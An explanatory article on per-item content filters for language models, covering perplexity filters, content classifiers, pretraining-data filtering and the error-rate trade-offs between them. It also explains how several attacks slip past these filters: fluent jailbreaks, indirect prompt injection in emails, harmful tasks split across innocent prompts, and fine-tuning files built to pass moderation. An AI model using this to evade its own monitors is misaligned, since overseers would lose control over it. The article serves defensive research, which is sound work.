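# Content filters that score examples one at a time, and the harmful data they miss

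## What is a filter that scores examples one at a time?

A content filter is a program that controls which text can enter or leave an AI system. Companies that build large language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write from enormous collections of text) use filters to keep out material such as weapons instructions, threats and hateful text. Most of these filters score each piece of text on its own, without using information from earlier pieces, and block it if the score is too high.

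Scoring examples one at a time works fairly well when the harm is visible in a single text. But some harm appears only when many texts are combined. A file of training examples can look harmless line by line and still change a model for the worse, and a series of innocent questions can together produce a dangerous answer. A filter that scores each text alone can apply its standard correctly to every one of them and still let them all through.

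### A score and a threshold

A per-item filter, which some researchers call "pointwise", consists of a function f and a threshold θ. The function takes only one text, x, and returns a number, f(x). The filter blocks x whenever f(x) ≥ θ. The number might be a count of forbidden words, the text's perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model), or the output of a content classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text breaks a content rule.

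The definition doesn't specify how good f must be. Even if f uses the best model in the world, it is still a per-item filter as long as the model gets one text at a time. A better model would catch some of the harmful texts that a filter misses, but not those that contain no evidence of harm.

A monitor is a second system that watches an AI model at work and flags harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) distinguishes which part of the record a monitor receives, how often it checks, how it scores what it receives, and the threshold at which it raises a flag. A per-item filter receives only one item at a time, however good its timing, scoring and threshold are.

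What counts as an item is partly a matter of choice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that judges single tokens (words or fragments of words) in training data, where most earlier work judged whole documents. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has moved to larger items for live conversations. Its earlier classifiers scored the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, and testers got past them with answers that look innocent without the prompt. The replacement scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. That is roughly half the rate, though two failures are too few to estimate a rate reliably. A larger item can evidently include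 evidence that is lost when its parts are scored separately, but the filter still ignores anything outside the item.

### Where providers use them

Developers can filter data before pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document in such a collection for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. With the threshold at 0.939, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The team found no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge. The classifier that was most accurate on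 a test set of synthetic documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost too much to run on the whole collection, so the team scanned it with a much smaller model. *Deep Ignorance*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a cheaper method that keeps documents with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, about 90% of the total, without further checks and sends only the rest to a classifier.

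Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Some providers let customers fine-tune models on their own files. This gives strangers some influence over how a model behaves, so the providers check the files. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one such check, for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds anything above a set severity, the job fails before training starts and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft also tests the finished model, as does OpenAI, whose tests cover 13 safety categories according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. These later tests examine the model's behaviour, which a filter that scores training examples one at a time cannot measure. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs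 from 6 January 2027. Anyone else who trains a model on outside data still has to decide which data to allow.

The filters most people encounter check live prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses very little compute screens all traffic, working from the model's internal activity. Whatever it flags goes to a second classifier, which uses more compute and makes the final decision. Over a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version, and added about 1% to the cost of computing.

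### Two error rates, and a number that hides them

Two figures describe a filter at any given threshold: the detection rate, which is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so catching more harmful items also means flagging more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for the model Claude Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. For users, the margin led to refusals and "fallbacks", where a weaker model takes over the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update to those safeguards cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing.

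A filter's false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless texts are used to measure it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam and 26.05% of those in a harder one. The same filter would wrongly flag a much larger share of requests for a provider whose customers are mostly chemists than for one whose customers want help with email.

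To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors with the same AUROC can still differ in how much they catch at a given false positive rate, because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no provider could use in practice. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a language model auditor that investigates whole fine-tuning jobs, rather than single examples, and gives each job a risk score from 0 to 10. The same statistics apply to it. When the auditor could look only at the training data, its AUROC was 0.849, and it detected 23.1% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. When it could also question the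 models and run a standard safety test, its AUROC was again 0.849, but it detected 35.6% of harmful jobs at that false positive rate. The version with the highest detection at that rate, 56.2%, had an AUROC of only 0.811.

### When harm is rare

The rarer the harm, the lower a filter's false positive rate has to be. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 harmful prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones.

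| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the roughly 10,090 flags, 90 are correct, which is less than 1%. If the false positive rate fell to 0.05% and detection stayed at 90%, which is a generous assumption, there would be about 500 false flags, and roughly 15% of all flags would be correct.

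Statisticians call ignoring this the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, guards against it by reporting how often a flag would be correct if 8% of cases were bad. At that prevalence, about 89% of flags from the filter in the table would be correct, with no change to the filter. The problem is also familiar outside security. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which draws lessons from the automatic quality checks at MagicSchool, an educational AI company, reports that once real failures become rare, even a 1% false positive rate produces false alarms that far outnumber them and overwhelm the people who review the flags. Benchmarks tend to allow higher rates. Pramod and colleagues measure how much misuse a monitor catches while its false positive rate stays under 10%, which is reasonable for comparing monitors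 but would allow nearly 100,000 false alarms on the million prompts above.

For the same reason, lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch harmful items that look ordinary. If those items score low, a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch an enormous number of harmless items that score just as low.

### Why providers judge items singly

Despite these limits, filters score one item at a time mainly because looking at more is slow. A user is waiting for the answer, and Anthropic's classifiers have to score it while the model is still writing it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) calculates that comparing a new request with every earlier conversation takes work proportional to the number of conversations, and that regrouping all of them from scratch takes work proportional to the square of that number. With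 a million conversations on record, one new request would need a million comparisons, and regrouping would need roughly a trillion. A per-item filter does the same small amount of work however many conversations are on record.

Because the filter scores each example independently, thousands of machines can also each process a share of a pretraining collection, in any order, without sharing results. EleutherAI cites this as an advantage of its word list, which runs on ordinary processors and takes negligible compute.

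Privacy is another reason to score examples one at a time. The filter can discard each example as soon as it has a score, whereas comparing examples over time requires keeping a record. Microsoft promises not to store training data in connection with its safety evaluation, and keeps only the final decision on whether the customer may deploy the model.

Finally, a provider can explain a per-item decision. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, posted the rejection notice that Microsoft's service returned for one of her organisation's files. The notice gave the type of harm and a count, "violence (70)", and a heading for the line numbers of sample offending lines. She objected that her organisation needed those examples to train its own classifier. She may well have been right, and she could object on those grounds because the notice referred to particular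 examples. If it had reported only that the file as a whole had an unusual statistical profile, she would have had nothing to fix and little to dispute.

### Counting flags is still per-item filtering

That "70" might suggest that Microsoft had judged the file as a whole. An error message quoted in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, might suggest the same about OpenAI. According to the message, a training file contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The developer had already run every line through OpenAI's public classifier and found hardly anything, and wondered whether the upload check was stricter or whether some hidden threshold applied to the total.

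In a file of 1,000 harmless examples, a filter with a 1% false positive rate will flag about ten by mistake. If a single flag were enough to reject a file, and the mistakes were independent, only about one such file in 23,000 would pass. So it makes sense to reject a file only when the number of flagged examples exceeds some limit k.

But the tally adds up verdicts that the filter has already reached separately. If every example scores below θ, the count is zero, and it stays at zero for a file of ten examples or ten million. A near miss contributes exactly as much as a recipe for soup. (A rule that added up the scores themselves, before any threshold, would keep the near misses, and that is a different method with different statistics.)

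Providers keep similar tallies on live traffic. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns an organisation that reaches high levels "repeatedly", and cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. OpenAI also lists notices that users of its developer interface and its coding tool Codex may see. Some state that the user's conversations "have multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity or biological safety risk. Because these tallies count flags, they miss any account whose requests are never flagged.

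### Three ways in which harm can be present

A single example can be harmful on its own. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous regardless of what the other examples contain. A per-item filter is the right tool for catching this kind of harm, and how well it works depends only on how good its scoring function is.

Harm can also come from the combined effect of training on many examples. Egler and colleagues assembled eight published attacks on fine-tuning services that used training examples content moderation let through. In one attack, the training file contained only number sequences written by a badly behaved model. They conclude that filters on individual examples are not enough. For models that learn from captioned pictures, *TraceGuard* (2026) argues that data poisoning (planting data that corrupts what a model learns) works through the combined effect of the planted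 samples, while existing defences judge each image-text pair separately. When the harm comes entirely from the combination, there may be no single harmful example. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training without anyone intending it.

Someone can also spread a harmful task over many prompts, which is called decomposition. Pramod and colleagues define it strictly, as a set of requests that together are enough to accomplish the harmful goal, though no single request is. The prompts may come from one account or several. Brown and colleagues describe an operation against thirty targets that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers divided the work into small, innocent-looking jobs for Claude, and Anthropic recognised the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

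When someone divides a task across several prompts, a reader who saw all the prompts together would often recognize their purpose, so the difficulty is in gathering them. A provider checking training data may have the entire file from the start, read every line, and still find nothing wrong, because the harm does not exist until a model has trained on the data.

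## What does a perplexity filter measure, and what does it miss?

Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is, is one of the simplest scores a per-item filter can use. It requires only a language model and a threshold, with no list of forbidden topics or labelled examples of harm. Using it as a safety check assumes that harmful text is harder to predict than harmless text. This assumption held for one kind of attack but not for harmful text that reads normally.

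### The formula

A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text x of t tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all t tokens and p is the probability from some chosen reference model. The quantity −log p is called a token's surprisal. It is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, and it can never be lower than 1.

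Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, and exp(1.04) is 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick from 2.83 equally likely tokens. Now add a fifth token with probability 0.001. Its surprisal is 6.91, so the average rises to 2.21 and the perplexity more than triples, to 9.1. But if the same token comes after 100 tokens like the first four, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 3.0, because the average spreads one large surprisal over 101 tokens.

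Windowed perplexity counters this dilution. The filter cuts the text into short windows, often of ten tokens, computes the perplexity of each, and uses the highest. In the table below, ordinary tokens have the probabilities from the example and odd tokens have probability 0.001.

| Text | Perplexity of the whole text | Highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tokens | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 ordinary tokens and 1 odd one | 3.0 | about 5 |
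| 100 ordinary tokens, then 20 odd ones | 7.5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 ordinary tokens, then 20 odd ones | 3.2 | 1,000 |

Windows make a short odd passage visible inside a long text. They do nothing for a text that has no odd passage.

### The attack it was built for

In 2023 researchers showed that a program could find strings of gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, made chatbots answer it. Prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse are called jailbreaks. Because these jailbreaks looked bizarre, measuring perplexity was an obvious way to try to detect them.

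Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 attack prompts with gibberish suffixes and scored them with GPT-2, a small and already old language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Because the attacks were fairly long and the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity were mostly short, they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In testing, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. It caught none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand, because those had about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

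Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain perplexity filter and one with ten-token windows. Both caught nearly every gibberish attack on five models. The team set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard list of harmful requests in plain English. A plainly worded request for help with a crime therefore passed by design, and only the gibberish after it could trigger the filter.

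On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that rejects everything it flags.

### Later tests, on more fluent text

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter as a defense for its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless emails. It then caught 68.75% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro from a method that produces unreadable strings, but none from two methods that write readable sentences. When the team compared window sizes, twenty tokens worked best, with 90.5% detection at the same false positive rate.

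The team had expected the zeros, since they state that the defence should work only on prompts that people cannot interpret. They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold and window size may not suit every topic.

For an August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. They tested each prompt on six open-weight models at five filter thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

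The 3,000 records are the same 100 prompts repeated across models and thresholds, so they provide much less independent evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would. Ordinary perplexity is also part of how Pratap and colleagues define the jailbreaks they study, so a detection rate near zero is almost inevitable. The audit shows that fluent jailbreaks are easy to find in public and still work on some recent models, mainly two of the six, but we can't use it to estimate what share of real attacks is fluent.

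Fluent manipulation also occurs in online shopping, where sellers can add arguments to their product listings so that an AI system ranks those listings first. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that a windowed filter caught 2.8% of one type of such text and 5.4% of another, at a false positive rate of 1.3%. Its AUROC was 0.664. A detector that only counted characters scored 0.988, because the manipulated listings in this test were unusually long.

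Yu and colleagues also ran their filter on a separate collection of optimised strings, where perplexity was a much better signal (AUROC 0.92). But the threshold of 20,000 they had chosen on their own data caught only 22% of the strings. A threshold of about 8,757 would have given a 1% false positive rate on the new collection. So even where perplexity works, a provider has to recalibrate the threshold for each kind of text.

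*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well perplexity separated harmful documents from harmless ones in three collections that AI systems search for answers. The AUROC was 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197. The last figure means that the harmful documents in the third collection were usually more fluent than the harmless ones. Flagging unusually fluent text instead would improve detection in that collection but worsen it in the second.

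The most favourable recent evidence for windowed perplexity comes from Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026). In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, they made the test deliberately hard by choosing harmless prompts whose perplexities had the same distribution as those of fluent attacks. Plain perplexity was therefore bound to fail, and its AUROC on six models was between 0.46 and 0.51. Windowed perplexity still reached 0.77 to 0.91. Some of the attacks were gibberish, but the result suggests that many attacks with ordinary average perplexity contain an unusual stretch. The best window was one, ten or fifteen tokens long, depending on the model. A window of twenty tokens, which had worked best for Gemini, was consistently worse.

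Alshaalan and Rodrigues improved on windows by keeping a running total along the prompt. The total rises when tokens are harder to predict than a baseline, falls when they are easier, and never drops below zero. The filter flags the prompt if the total gets high enough. On one model, LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of surprisals had an AUROC of 0.918, against 0.783 for a filter that used only the most surprising token, so many slightly odd tokens in a row can be better evidence than one very odd token. But the method still judges each prompt alone, and it looks for a suffix that differs from the text before it.

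### Typical text can be harmful

All of these failures have the same cause. Low perplexity means that a text is typical for the reference model. It doesn't mean that the text is true, kind or safe. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates the problem with GPT-2's scores for three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
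| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Reversing the meaning of the sentence less than doubles its perplexity, while a typo that doesn't change the meaning raises it nearly eightfold. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block the version with the typo and pass both the original opinion and its opposite.

Reference models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and many people write threats and fraud fluently. A familiar hateful slogan probably has very low perplexity because it is familiar. The filter's mistakes on harmless text mostly affect people who write in code, in mathematical notation, or in a language that the reference model learned badly.

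Perplexity is a better warning sign when normal text is narrow and repetitive. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a language model trained on normal computer system logs. The model flags entries whose perplexity, given the earlier entries, is above a threshold. This method relies on the stated assumption that attacks leave entries with different vocabulary, syntax or order from normal ones. That is plausible for logs, which machines write in a few fixed formats, but much less plausible for the full range of things people might ask a chatbot.

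### A fluent example still has a gradient

Perplexity is also a poor guide to how much training on an example will change a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in the example more probable, and the gradient gives the direction and relative size of that adjustment. A language model computes a raw score for every possible token, then converts the scores to probabilities. If a token in the example has probability p, the gradient pushes its raw score up in proportion to 1 − p.

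In training, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001. The less likely token has about ten times the surprisal but only about twice the gradient. How far the parameters move also depends on the rest of the network and on the training settings. The gradient is zero only when p is exactly 1, so any text with a perplexity above 1 still has some effect on the model.

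A dataset's effect on a model depends on whether its examples push the model in the same direction or cancel out. For example, a model might answer a certain kind of question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. In one dataset the answers are evenly split, and in another every answer is "yes". Every answer in both datasets has a perplexity of 2, so no perplexity threshold could separate them. Training on the first leaves the model roughly where it was, because the pushes toward "yes" and "no" balance. Training on the second teaches it to say "yes" every time, through thousands of small pushes in one direction.

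*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of programming samples in training data with an estimate of how much each one helped a model on coding tasks. On a Java test, samples with low and high perplexity both seemed more useful than those in the middle. Other tests showed different patterns, and the differences were small on all of them. The study concludes that perplexity is ineffective at finding the most useful samples. It measured benefit rather than harm, but it is hard to see why perplexity would be better at finding harmful samples.

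### Perplexity as a test of quality

Developers also use perplexity to throw out badly written training data, which has little to do with safety. For *LegalOne* (2026), a family of models for legal reasoning, the developers scored their data with a small language model, found that high perplexity went with poor quality, and dropped every sample that scored above 30. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of filtering has performed well but is slow, and unreliable on noisy or unusual text. The paper's alternative uses word frequencies and takes less than a thousandth of the time.

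A perplexity filter favours fluent text, including fluent harmful text. Suppose ten documents in a collection of 1,000 are harmful, and all ten are well written. If the filter removes half of the harmless documents and none of the harmful ones, the harmful share rises from 1% to about 2%.

*SynthCoder* (2025), which presents a code-completion model, describes an unusual filter that removed predictable text as well as unpredictable text. The developers discarded the 5% of samples with the highest perplexity, where errors were more common, and the 5% with the lowest, which they reasoned the model had probably already mastered. They did this to make training more effective, and removing the lowest 5% would still leave most fluent examples in the data.

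Other quality filters can remove far more data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) calculates that DCLM-Baseline, a dataset built with a quality classifier and deduplication, keeps 2.1% of the tokens in the original pool. The same paper finds that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality data. If that is right, the messy text these filters are mainly designed to remove may not be the text developers should worry about most.

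### A cheap check for one kind of input

A perplexity filter is still worth having. It catches machine-made gibberish well, and Shi and colleagues point out that it might add no computation if a provider implements it properly, because the model already calculates the necessary probabilities. Because some alarms will be false, Jain and colleagues sensibly suggest sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

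Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested an arrangement like this on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. Their running-total detector checked every prompt and passed only the suspicious ones to LLaMA Guard, a content classifier that takes about half a second per prompt. This cut calls to one version of the classifier by 42%, with about the same overall accuracy. A windowed perplexity filter in the same role cut them by 18%.

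But a gate like this also lets some prompts bypass the classifier. Every attack in that test had an optimised suffix, which the gate could detect. A harmful request in ordinary English has no such suffix, so it could reach the model without being classified. A provider that wants to stop those requests too should add checks when perplexity is high, but still run its usual checks when perplexity is low.

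## What do content classifiers catch, and where do they stop?

Content classifiers are the usual check for fluent text. Because they respond to meaning as well as wording, they can flag a well-written request for help with a crime, which a perplexity filter would pass. The best classifiers now catch nearly all plainly harmful text, and filtering documents one at a time has kept dangerous knowledge out of models. But classifiers learn from labels that describe what a text contains, not how training on it would change a model.

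### How labels become a score

The developer of a classifier starts with a written policy and a set of texts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless under it. In training, the classifier gives each text a probability p of being harmful. The penalty is −log p if the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if the label is "harmless". For a text labelled harmful, the penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty. This average is smallest when p matches the share of similar texts that the labellers marked as harmful, so the classifier learns to predict the labellers' verdicts.

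Many classifiers give a separate probability for each category of harm. Suppose a post scores 0.82 for hate, 0.10 for violence and 0.01 for self-harm. If the threshold is 0.7 in every category, the filter blocks the post as hateful. A provider can also set a lower threshold in categories where a miss would be especially harmful.

Some classifiers are moderation services, such as OpenAI's, which run on the provider's computers and classify text that customers send. Others are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several, including Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from an 8-billion-parameter model, and ShieldGemma, whose versions range from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Another, HarmBench-Llama, was trained on labels from GPT-4. A guard model typically outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and its score can be the probability of "unsafe"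 divided by the combined probability of both words.

Anyone can also write a policy into a prompt and use a general-purpose language model to classify content. This requires no labelled examples, but the model has to rely on what it learned about harm in its own training.

### Error rates on easy and hard text

Published error rates depend heavily on the test. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Its prompt test used 1,100 harmful examples and 300 harmless ones, and left out borderline cases. The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, though with only 300 harmless examples, its actual false positive rate could still be nearly 1%. A general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, but took about 0.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.2 for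 Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, used harder material. The test combined about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. It included harmless prompts that look dangerous and hostile statements that contain no slurs. These are some of the results for prompted general-purpose models:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
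| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |

Llama flagged a sentence about coming out to one's parents, while OLMo passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so its developers had never trained it to find many of the items it missed. Hu and Waibl and colleagues tested mostly different systems, so the harder items can't fully explain the gap between their results.

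Prompted judges are also sensitive to format. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of twelve tests.

The probabilities are also unreliable, and all six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. The standard correction divides the log-odds of each verdict by a number called the temperature, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a stated confidence of 99% becomes about 62%. The correction makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change the order of the items, so the classifier can't separate harmful from harmless text any better than before.

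Some classifiers respond more to a text's form than to its meaning. Waibl and colleagues tested harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Every detector built specifically for jailbreaks flagged more than a quarter of these requests on average, and the commercial product Lakera Guard flagged 81.9%.

The team also found a shortcut in their own benchmark. A small model from Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful items, far more than its rivals, but another Mistral model had written the synthetic ones. After a different model paraphrased those items, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. Waibl and colleagues attribute the extra points to statistical traces left by the model that wrote the items, which a related model could detect. A classifier can therefore do well on a test partly by recognising where the text came from.

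### Where per-item filtering works best

The strongest case for per-item filtering is removing dangerous knowledge. If a filter finds and removes every document that explains a hazardous laboratory method, the model has no document to learn it from.

EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They built a list of about 6,000 key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents, and trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. In the main stage of pretraining, they used only the list and removed every document containing two or more of its terms, which was 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final stage with more scientific text, they compared using the list alone with having the classifier review the documents the list flagged. The list alone removed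 9.36% of documents. The classifier cleared nearly half of those, reducing the share removed to 4.96%.

The filtered models performed at chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer separately instead of choosing from a visible list, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

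A list of words did a surprising amount of the filtering. Hazardous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, so even a crude filter can find most of it if the developer is willing to lose a good deal of harmless biology. However, the filter controls only what a model learns in training. When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully.

Removing whole documents is wasteful if only a few sentences are dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but received no training signal from them. In another, a blank marker also replaced each one, so the model never saw them.

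The second version worked better. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained this way. For whole-document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams, the models trained on filtered data scored around chance. They were also slightly worse at biology, which borders on medicine, but not at more distant subjects.

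Chen and colleagues, whose filter removed about a third of a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons, compared six ways of scoring documents. One of them used perplexity better than a plain perplexity filter does, by comparing an ordinary model with a "canary" model that the team had specialised on harmful documents. A text counted as harmful if it was much more predictable to the canary than to the ordinary model. Merely fluent text is predictable to both models, so the difference between their scores depends more on the subject.

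### Harmful content and harmful training effect

All these filters rely on the assumption that text about a dangerous subject is also the text that makes a model dangerous. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this is an approximation. Their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, but they want to remove tokens that improve medical ability. They warn that some data improves the ability without containing the knowledge, and that the classifier might miss highly influential tokens. Their results suggest that the approximation is good for factual knowledge, but it can fail completely for other kinds of harm.

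"Is this text harmful?" is a question about the text, and a person can answer it by reading. "Would training on this text do harm?" is a question about what happens to a model. One way to define the training effect of an example x is

E(x) = H(M trained on D) − H(M trained on D without x)

where M is the starting model, D is the dataset that contains x, and H is some measure of harmful behaviour. The same x can have a different effect on another model or in another dataset, so no reader could work out E(x) from the text alone. Measuring it for every example in a file of 1,000 would take 1,001 training runs, one on the full file and one with each example left out.

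Even those measurements could mislead. Suppose a model learns a bad habit whenever its training data includes at least 100 examples of a certain kind, and the file has 1,000 of them. Removing any one leaves 999, so the model still learns the habit. Each example therefore has a training effect of zero, even though together they caused all of the harm.

A classifier trained on content labels never receives a value of E(x) for any example. Its training penalty depends only on whether it matched the labellers, who judged the text. The two properties often coincide, but not always:

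| | Training does harm | Training does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful text** | Weapons instructions that teach a model to help build weapons | Hateful posts that teach a classifier to recognise hate |
| **Harmless text** | Ordinary-looking examples that together weaken a model's safeguards | Most training data |

Filtering can backfire even when it removes text that is harmful. EleutherAI discusses two studies in which researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. EleutherAI tentatively suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with crimes. A model can develop a propensity without learning any particular fact, so there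 may be no small set of documents to remove.

### A moderation check on harmful datasets

Egler and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning on each of their eight attack datasets produced a model that would give harmful answers. They then ran the datasets through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged no examples in most of them.

The team had adapted the two most-flagged datasets from HelpSteer, a public collection of prompts and answers. The service also flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer itself, which was one of the team's harmless comparison datasets. A provider that rejected files by number of flags would therefore have rejected HelpSteer before most of the attacks.

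One of the adapted datasets consisted of 990 HelpSteer examples plus attack data that made up 1% of the total. The service flagged none of the attack data, but it did flag a passage of rather mild reflections on death. If it flagged these 990 examples at the same rate as the rest of HelpSteer, it would have flagged about 106. Deleting those would have raised the attack data's share from 1% to about 1.1%.

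These results don't show how common such datasets are. Egler and colleagues deliberately chose attacks whose examples look harmless one at a time, so the low number of flags is unsurprising, and they checked only one moderation service. But a few confirmed cases are enough to show that a file can be unsafe to train on even if every example in it passes moderation.

The datasets also passed for different reasons. Two of them contained encoded harmful text that the service couldn't decode. Another contained only sequences of numbers with no hidden message, so better decoding wouldn't have helped.

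### Would a better classifier be enough?

For dangerous knowledge, better classifiers could probably fix these failures. EleutherAI expects improving the accuracy of its filters to be "a tractable engineering problem". Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their classifier's decisions and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, which implies that a more accurate classifier would be worth the effort. They could also make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and training a larger model, though this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

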